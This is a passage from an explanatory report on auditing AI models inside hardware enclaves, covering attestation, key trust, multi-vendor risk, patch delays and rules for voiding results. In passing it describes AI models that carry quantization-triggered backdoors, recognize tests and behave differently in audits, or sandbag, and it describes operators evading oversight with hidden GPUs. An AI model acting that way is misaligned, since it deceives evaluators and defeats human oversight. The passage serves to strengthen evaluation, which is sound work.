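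RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes the model (the trained network) from the system that a company builds around it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to specify which model or system configuration they tested. An enclave audit can do this by hashing a list of all the parts. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft Azure's confidential inference service already does something similar by publishing a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt. A developer that wants to keep its system prompt secret could publish only the hash.

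Tools outside the enclave are harder to tie to the audit result because their output can change without changing any hash. For example, a web search may return a malicious page that wasn't there during the audit.

### Converted copies

Quantizing a model in good faith often does little harm. Schnabl and colleagues' 4-bit copy of Llama got 56.2% of its readable answers right on academic questions, compared with 57.5% for an 8-bit copy. They suggest that a developer could audit a quantized copy, deploy the full model, and use the prepare record to persuade others that the audit is a valid approximation.

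A record linking a deployed copy to the audited model proves only where the copy came from. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, showed that a model can pass its tests at full precision and misbehave once it is quantized. An evaluator should insist on testing the exact file that customers will use.

Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to test a model other than the one in use. A helpful-only model, which never learned to refuse, is better for measuring dangerous skills, but its weights differ from those of the public model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes signed records that could connect the two. An enclave hashes a model before and after fine-tuning, along with the tokenizer, the training settings and any extra data, and signs the hashes together. Two such records could show that the helpful-only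 model and the public one came from the same parent. On an Intel and NVIDIA machine, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

### When to audit again

A hash changes completely if a developer alters one bit, so it doesn't show whether an update is trivial or dangerous, and someone has to decide which changes matter.

The law leaves fairly open how much a model can change before it should be treated as new. California requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, a duty that National Law Review lists as already in force. The European Commission's research service, the JRC, has studied how to measure changes in a model's behavior to help decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Companies' promises can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier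 Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company no credit for its evaluation schedule because the company promised to re-evaluate before major updates but didn't say how often it would test.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) offers a sensible principle, which is that an update reopens only the evidence it affects. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) suggests some triggers for fresh evidence, including a major successor, a material change in tools and a review date set in advance. Applied to an enclave audit, these ideas might lead to rules like these:

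| Change | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Further training, a new adapter or a quantized copy | Repeat the whole audit |
| A new system prompt or filter | Repeat the tests of refusals and harmful answers, but keep the results for the bare model's skills |
| A new tool, or much longer conversations | Add tests of what the model can now do |
| No change, but the review date has passed | Check whether people have found better ways to draw out the model's abilities |

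Enclaves make repeat audits easier. Lawyers and code reviewers do most of their work during the first audit, and the approved program can then run on new weights with little further effort. But each run reveals a little more about the tests, so the evaluator should replace some of the test questions each time.

### An unaudited model on the next machine

An attestation covers only one enclave. The operator can start a second virtual machine beside it, with a different model and no safeguards, and the first enclave cannot detect it.

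Gloria Z, who wrote her analysis as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how much computation hidden GPUs could perform. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the operator hides 1% of them, the 100 hidden GPUs perform 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would reach 10²⁴ operations, the "strict threshold" in MIRI's proposed treaty, in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, which she rounds to 100.

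The hidden GPUs would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁶ training operations, the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. But running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the operator could start serving an unaudited model the same day. If the GPUs were B200s, they would fill twelve eight-GPU servers, each of which could hold a trillion-parameter model.

This doesn't affect a customer who checks the signed record with every answer, because an unaudited model can't produce that record. But it is a problem for a regulator who wants to know about every use of a model, including use by the developer's own staff. California addresses internal use by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

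Gloria Z suggests several ways to look for hidden work. Inspectors could compare a data centre's power use and network traffic with the jobs it declares, or pick some of those jobs at random and run them again. They could also send a GPU a calculation that requires the weights it is supposed to be holding. If another model is in its memory, the answer will come late. But these methods together would have to account for more than 99% of an operator's computing to catch it hiding 1%.

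### A genuine record of a misleading test

Everything so far concerns integrity, meaning that the agreed test ran on the stated model. Validity is separate, and means that the test measures the danger people care about and that the model would behave the same way in use. In the Cambridge prototype, for example, a small classifier judged whether replies were toxic, and the enclave signs the resulting score whether or not those judgments are right.

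Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, present a system that lets the developer of an AI agent prove that a particular open-source safety filter, or guardrail, checked a response. They tried to cheat the system by changing the guardrail's code, the attestation and the response, and the verification caught every attempt.

The proof worked much better than the guardrail. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails the team tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content, so nearly half could have reached users with a valid proof attached. A dishonest developer could let even more through on purpose, because the guardrail is public and the developer can practise on a copy until harmful answers get past it. In the team's example, a financial news agent gives false advice and still presents a genuine proof. The team warns against advertising proof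 of a guardrail as proof of safety.

Some frontier models can recognize tests, so they can behave differently in an audit than in deployment even if the developer does nothing to cause it. The hashes would still match, because the weights are the same in both settings. Similarly, a certificate showing that Volkswagen's test cars and showroom cars ran identical software would have been accurate but would not have revealed the cheating.

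An enclave may make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. Enclaves normally have no internet access, and a model that expects to use tools could notice that they are missing. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance, and an evaluator could include such methods in the agreed code.

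An evaluator could also mix test questions with ordinary requests to the public service, as Dittmar and colleagues did with Apple's model. If the service used attested inference, the signed record would prove which model had answered. The test would be harder for the model to detect, since the software, system prompt and tools would be the ones customers use. But the questions would still have to resemble customers' requests, which is difficult when testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

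## Who must still be trusted and how to limit the damage of a break

A signed record linking a score to a model is only as trustworthy as the key that signed it, so an evaluator has to trust the company that certified the key and several other parties.

### Who could cheat, and who would notice

A party can be dangerous without being dishonest, because a government could coerce it or a thief could steal its keys.

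| Party | What it could do | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor maker | Certify an enclave that doesn't exist and collect whatever the two sides send it | Probably not, because the report is valid |
| GPU maker | Vouch for a GPU that copies out the weights | Probably not |
| Authors of closed firmware, usually the chip makers | Hide a way into the enclave's memory, or leave one by mistake | Perhaps years later, if a researcher finds it |
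| Verification service | Approve a false or outdated machine | Yes, if the evaluator keeps the original report and has someone else check it |
| Host | Tamper with the server, watch its memory use or stop it | A shutdown at once, tampering only with a timely inspection, watching hardly ever |
| Code reviewers | Approve a program that leaks | Yes, if other people can read the code later |

Code reviewers must still be trusted, however good the hardware becomes. *Kettle* (2026), a proposal for building software inside enclaves, notes that attestation can't reveal the intent behind the code.

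The two chip makers don't automatically check each other either. A processor maker could pair a false enclave with a genuine report from a GPU elsewhere, a technique TEE.fail demonstrated. A GPU maker could leak the weights from a machine whose processor is sound.

### Where the keys come from

Older documents on Intel's SGX describe two secret keys in each chip, according to heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX*. Intel generates a provisioning key, burns it into the chip and keeps a copy in a guarded data centre. It also burns in a sealing key, which protects data that enclaves store. Intel says it removes all traces of the sealing key from its systems, but customers cannot confirm this.

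AMD's chips can sign reports with a key derived from the chip's own secrets. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an alternative that AMD offers cloud companies, a key derived from a seed that AMD manages for each company. AMD therefore has what it needs to recreate that key. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) specifies a separate root key for each product line, so a thief who stole one root key couldn't certify seed-derived keys for every AMD server.

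A manufacturer that can imitate a chip can't necessarily open an enclave that is already running. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a manufacturer colluding with a spy agency could add a fake enclave to a network, perhaps undetected, but might be unable to decrypt a genuine one.

In an audit, the weights and prompts aren't in the enclave until their owners send them, so an attacker could capture them with a fake enclave. The attacker would still have to divert the connection to it, which is why Trask and colleagues expect cheating to require both the chip maker and the cloud company. But a government with power over both companies could order each to do its part.

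A list of approved processors wouldn't stop a dishonest chipmaker, which could certify another key under an approved chip's identifier. Recording the chip's public key wouldn't help if the chipmaker could recreate the matching private key. An evaluator would be harder to deceive if it inspected the server and then connected to it by cable.

Outsiders can sometimes extract these root keys too. The researcher Mark Ermolov read the provisioning key from a Celeron, a cheap, discontinued Intel processor. He needed physical access and used flaws that Intel says it has had patches for since 2017. Intel told heise online that this didn't threaten current servers. That was a fair answer about his method, but TEE.fail later extracted a different key from a fully updated server.

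### Chip makers and their governments

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. If a foreign institute tests an American model on their chips in an American cloud, every company involved answers to the US government. It is unclear whether that government could legally order a chip maker to certify a false enclave, but the institute couldn't rule out such an order by examining the hardware.

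How much this matters depends on the secret. Singapore's prompts about locally harmful content are probably not worth such an operation. A foreign government's classified hacking tests or a treaty inspection that could accuse an American company of breaking the rules might be.

According to Gloria Z, companies designed confidential computing to guard against a dishonest operator who wants to cut corners for money, but the opponent under a treaty could be a state with intelligence services, influence over chip makers and access to the machines long before inspectors arrive. Ansari judges that today's commercial attestation falls well short of a system that could withstand such a state, though the gap is narrowing.

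A rival state also has to consider whether the audits could continue during a dispute. If one country's companies certify all the chips, its government could order them to withdraw the certificates. Ansari describes a similar objection to letting a regulator disable chips remotely: many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so China has good reason to expect such pressure.

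Using a Chinese chip instead would only reverse the problem. An American developer would then have to send its weights to a machine that the Chinese government might be able to open.

### Chips that outsiders could inspect

Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest obstacle to using enclaves in AI governance. Anyone can rebuild open-source software and compare its hash, but a customer can't do the same with a processor, because its design, supply chain and manufacture are hidden. Even if an auditor were let into the factory, everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

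Open designs could remove part of this problem. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that checks its firmware and guards its keys. Outsiders can study them for mistakes and backdoors. Gloria Z points out that companies have already put some open designs into products, including Chromebooks. But a server with an open root of trust would still leave a good deal unverified:

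- **The rest of the processor.** TEE.fail exploited the way the chip encrypts memory, so publishing the design of the root of trust alone would not have prevented it.
- **Manufacture.** A published design doesn't show that the factory followed it. Inspectors can cut open sample chips, but this destroys them. If a factory had altered 1% of its chips, opening 100 at random would have a 63% chance of including an altered one, and the inspectors would still have to recognize the change. They would also have to choose the audit chip at random, or the host could supply a special one.
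- **The keys.** Someone still has to certify that a key belongs to a genuine chip.

Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of enclave hardware to accept. She thinks open designs mainly need money and commitment, whereas nobody has settled on a solution for the keys. One possibility is a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny random differences between chips, so the maker doesn't have to choose the key. Somebody trustworthy would still have to record which key came from which chip.

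New hardware will not arrive soon. Ansari cites an estimate that building compute meters into AI chips would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. A redesigned enclave could easily take as long, so evaluators who are planning audits today have to work with closed chips.

### Would three chip makers be safer than one?

Suppose an audit runs on enclaves from three makers, and each enclave independently has a 0.1 probability of breaking. If the evaluator accepts a score only when all three enclaves report it, a forger has to break all three, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. But each enclave needs the weights and prompts, so a thief has to break only one. The probability that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

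Using three makers therefore makes the score much harder to forge but the secrets easier to steal. A developer worried about its weights would have good reason to refuse the arrangement, even though an evaluator worried about a faked result might welcome it.

*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving each enclave only a piece of the secret. The messaging app Signal protects users' recovery secrets this way, with pieces in different kinds of enclave at different cloud companies. Suppose the secret is 7. To split it among three enclaves, someone picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The enclaves receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and reveal the 7, but many lines pass through any single point. A thief must therefore break at least two enclaves. If each has a 0.1 probability of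 being broken, independently of the others, the thief has a 0.028 probability of getting the secret.

Splitting works well for storing a key, but a model can't run on one piece of its weights. The enclaves could compute on the pieces jointly, using multiparty computation. Xu and colleagues report less than 18% overhead for this, but that is relative to ordinary multiparty computation, which is already very slow for a large model. In practice, the enclaves could split the key that decrypts the prompts and combine the pieces only for the audit, but the enclave running the test would then hold everything.

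These figures depend on the breaks being independent. Xu and colleagues assume that each kind of enclave needs its own exploit, citing the different attacks on Intel's and AMD's chips over the years. TEE.fail is strong evidence against this assumption, because deterministic memory encryption let Chuang and colleagues attack both companies' chips in the same way.

Suppose there is a 0.05 probability of a shared flaw that breaks all three enclaves. If there is no such flaw, each enclave breaks independently with a probability of about 0.053, so its total probability of breaking is still 0.1.

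| What the attacker wants | Enclaves to break | Probability if breaks are independent | Probability with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| To forge all three reports | All three | 0.001 | 0.050 |
| To steal a secret given to all three | Any one | 0.271 | 0.192 |
| To steal a secret split among the three | Any two | 0.028 | 0.058 |

The shared flaw makes forgery 50 times more likely, so the evaluator loses most of the benefit of using three makers. The developer's risk falls somewhat because the breaks tend to happen together, but it is still almost twice the risk of using one enclave.

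Using chipmakers from different countries doesn't guarantee independence either. Xu and colleagues ran their prototype on chips from Intel and from Hygon, a Chinese company whose early processors used a design licensed from AMD. A flaw in AMD's design could therefore affect Hygon's chips. Putting all three machines in one building would add another shared risk, because the same host could open every server.

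Most audits would do better with the arrangement Apple requires on Google's machines, where the attestation must rest on hardware from two companies. The secrets go to only one machine, but a forger has to defeat both companies' hardware. If the breaks are independent, the probability that both are defeated is 0.01. Someone who can read the enclave's memory directly can still steal the secrets.

### How slowly fixes arrive

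An evaluator can refuse any machine whose firmware is too old, but only if patched machines are available. *SoK* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2022) measured how long SGX fixes took to reach computers. Intel's fixes had to arrive through the BIOS, the software that starts a computer, because an update applied later by the operating system didn't restore the machine's trusted status. Each computer or motherboard maker therefore had to test and release its own version.

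The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and looked for fixes to six well-known flaws. After a flaw became public, the typical manufacturer took 52 days to release fixes for half of its affected products, while HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures understate the delay because they exclude products that never received a fix and the time owners took to install updates. By comparison, another study found that 78.8% of software flaws had a fix by the time they became public.

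The same researchers showed what such delays can cost. Secret Network, the blockchain service that shares one master key among its enclaves, was vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak. The timeline in SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* runs as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Researchers tell Intel about ÆPIC Leak |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | Van Schaik's team confirms that it affects Secret Network and warns the developers |
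| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops accepting new machines |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel begins withdrawing trust from unpatched machines |
| January 2023 | Popular servers and desktops are due to follow |

Intel originally planned to withdraw trust from vulnerable machines in March 2023, seven months after publication. In the meantime, its verification service kept rating them as fully trusted. The researchers bought one, joined the network and extracted the master key, which could decrypt every private transaction since the current chain began.

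Closing the network to new machines didn't remove the danger, because anyone who had already joined with a vulnerable machine had an encrypted copy of the key on disk and could extract the key later. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4% of the registered machines were potentially vulnerable. That estimate would not include a machine that an attacker had deliberately left unregistered, and nobody could tell whether someone had already stolen the key.

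The maker of PowerDVD, a program for playing Blu-ray discs, accepted outdated machines because few customers would update a BIOS to watch a film. Van Schaik and colleagues used a known attack, Foreshadow, to obtain the keys that protect the discs. Auditors could face similar pressure to accept an unpatched server if it were the only suitable one and the model was due for release the next week.

Cloud companies can probably patch faster than owners of home computers, and Intel's newer server platforms can now update through the operating system. But AMD's fixes for Mior and Skyfall still had to pass through server makers in late 2026, so evaluators should expect some delay.

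### Defences, in order of use

1. **Set a minimum firmware version.** The evaluator should also stop sending secrets as soon as a relevant attack becomes public, even if the chip maker's service still approves the machine. SGX.Fail suggests making such a freeze automatic. No minimum version will stop TEE.fail, for which neither AMD nor Intel has a firmware fix.

2. **Use a fresh enclave for each audit.** It should save nothing to disk and create new keys for every connection. Secret Network's attackers could wait because their machines kept the encrypted master key. In an audit enclave, the chip destroys the memory key at shutdown, so a later flaw shouldn't help a host who has kept a copy of the encrypted memory.

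3. **Retire prompts after use.** A leak discovered next year will then spoil fewer future tests. Retirement doesn't help if the prompts themselves contain dangerous information.

4. **Send less valuable secrets first.** The two sides can start with a smaller model and replaceable prompts, then send the rest in batches with separate keys. If the evaluator divides 1,000 prompts into ten batches and discovers a break after the third, at most 300 have leaked. It can also include a few invented facts that differ from one audit to the next. If a later model knows them, the evaluator will know which audit leaked.

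5. **Guard and seal the server.** Protection has to begin before the audit, because someone may have extracted the machine's key earlier. Sakurai notes that an owner can reset an Intel server's identity when installing it, which makes previously stolen keys less useful.

6. **Agree on what will void the result.** The two sides should do this before either knows the score, because a developer with a good score will be tempted to argue that a break didn't matter.

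Some parties will learn about a flaw before the evaluator does. Researchers often warn chip makers and large cloud companies months before publishing their findings, as with TDXRay. The host may be unable to reveal such a warning, but the audit contract could at least require the host to postpone the audit without giving a reason.

### When a break comes to light

A newly discovered flaw doesn't affect every earlier audit in the same way. A plan for voiding results should consider separately whether the flaw could have let someone read the prompts and whether it could have let someone forge the score.

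| What has come to light | What happens to the score | What happens to the secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The host could have read the enclave's memory | It stands if the host couldn't also change the answers, but nobody reuses the prompts | Both sides assume that the exposed data leaked |
| Someone could have forged the attestation | It is void unless other evidence shows where the audit ran | Both sides assume that everything they sent leaked |
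| The approved program contained a leak | It stands if the leak couldn't affect the answers | The owner of the exposed data assumes that it leaked |
| The server's seal was broken | It is suspended until an inspection, and void if tampering can't be ruled out | Both sides assume a leak unless the inspection shows otherwise |

To apply such rules, the evaluator must keep the original attestation reports, certificates, firmware versions and dates. It can then find every audit that ran on the affected hardware. Otherwise it might have to void every audit, including those that ran on unaffected hardware.

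The evaluator also needs a quick way to reject a compromised machine. Under Sakurai's proposal, an organization issues its own certificate for each processor it manages and can revoke that certificate without waiting for the chip maker. The prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm enclaves, and the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. A regulator could use this to keep its own list of inspected servers, provided its software fetched the latest revocations each time.

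After voiding a score, the evaluator can repeat the audit with new prompts on another machine, but that doesn't help a developer whose weights have leaked. The contract should therefore specify how soon each side must report a suspected theft, who investigates it and who pays for the loss.
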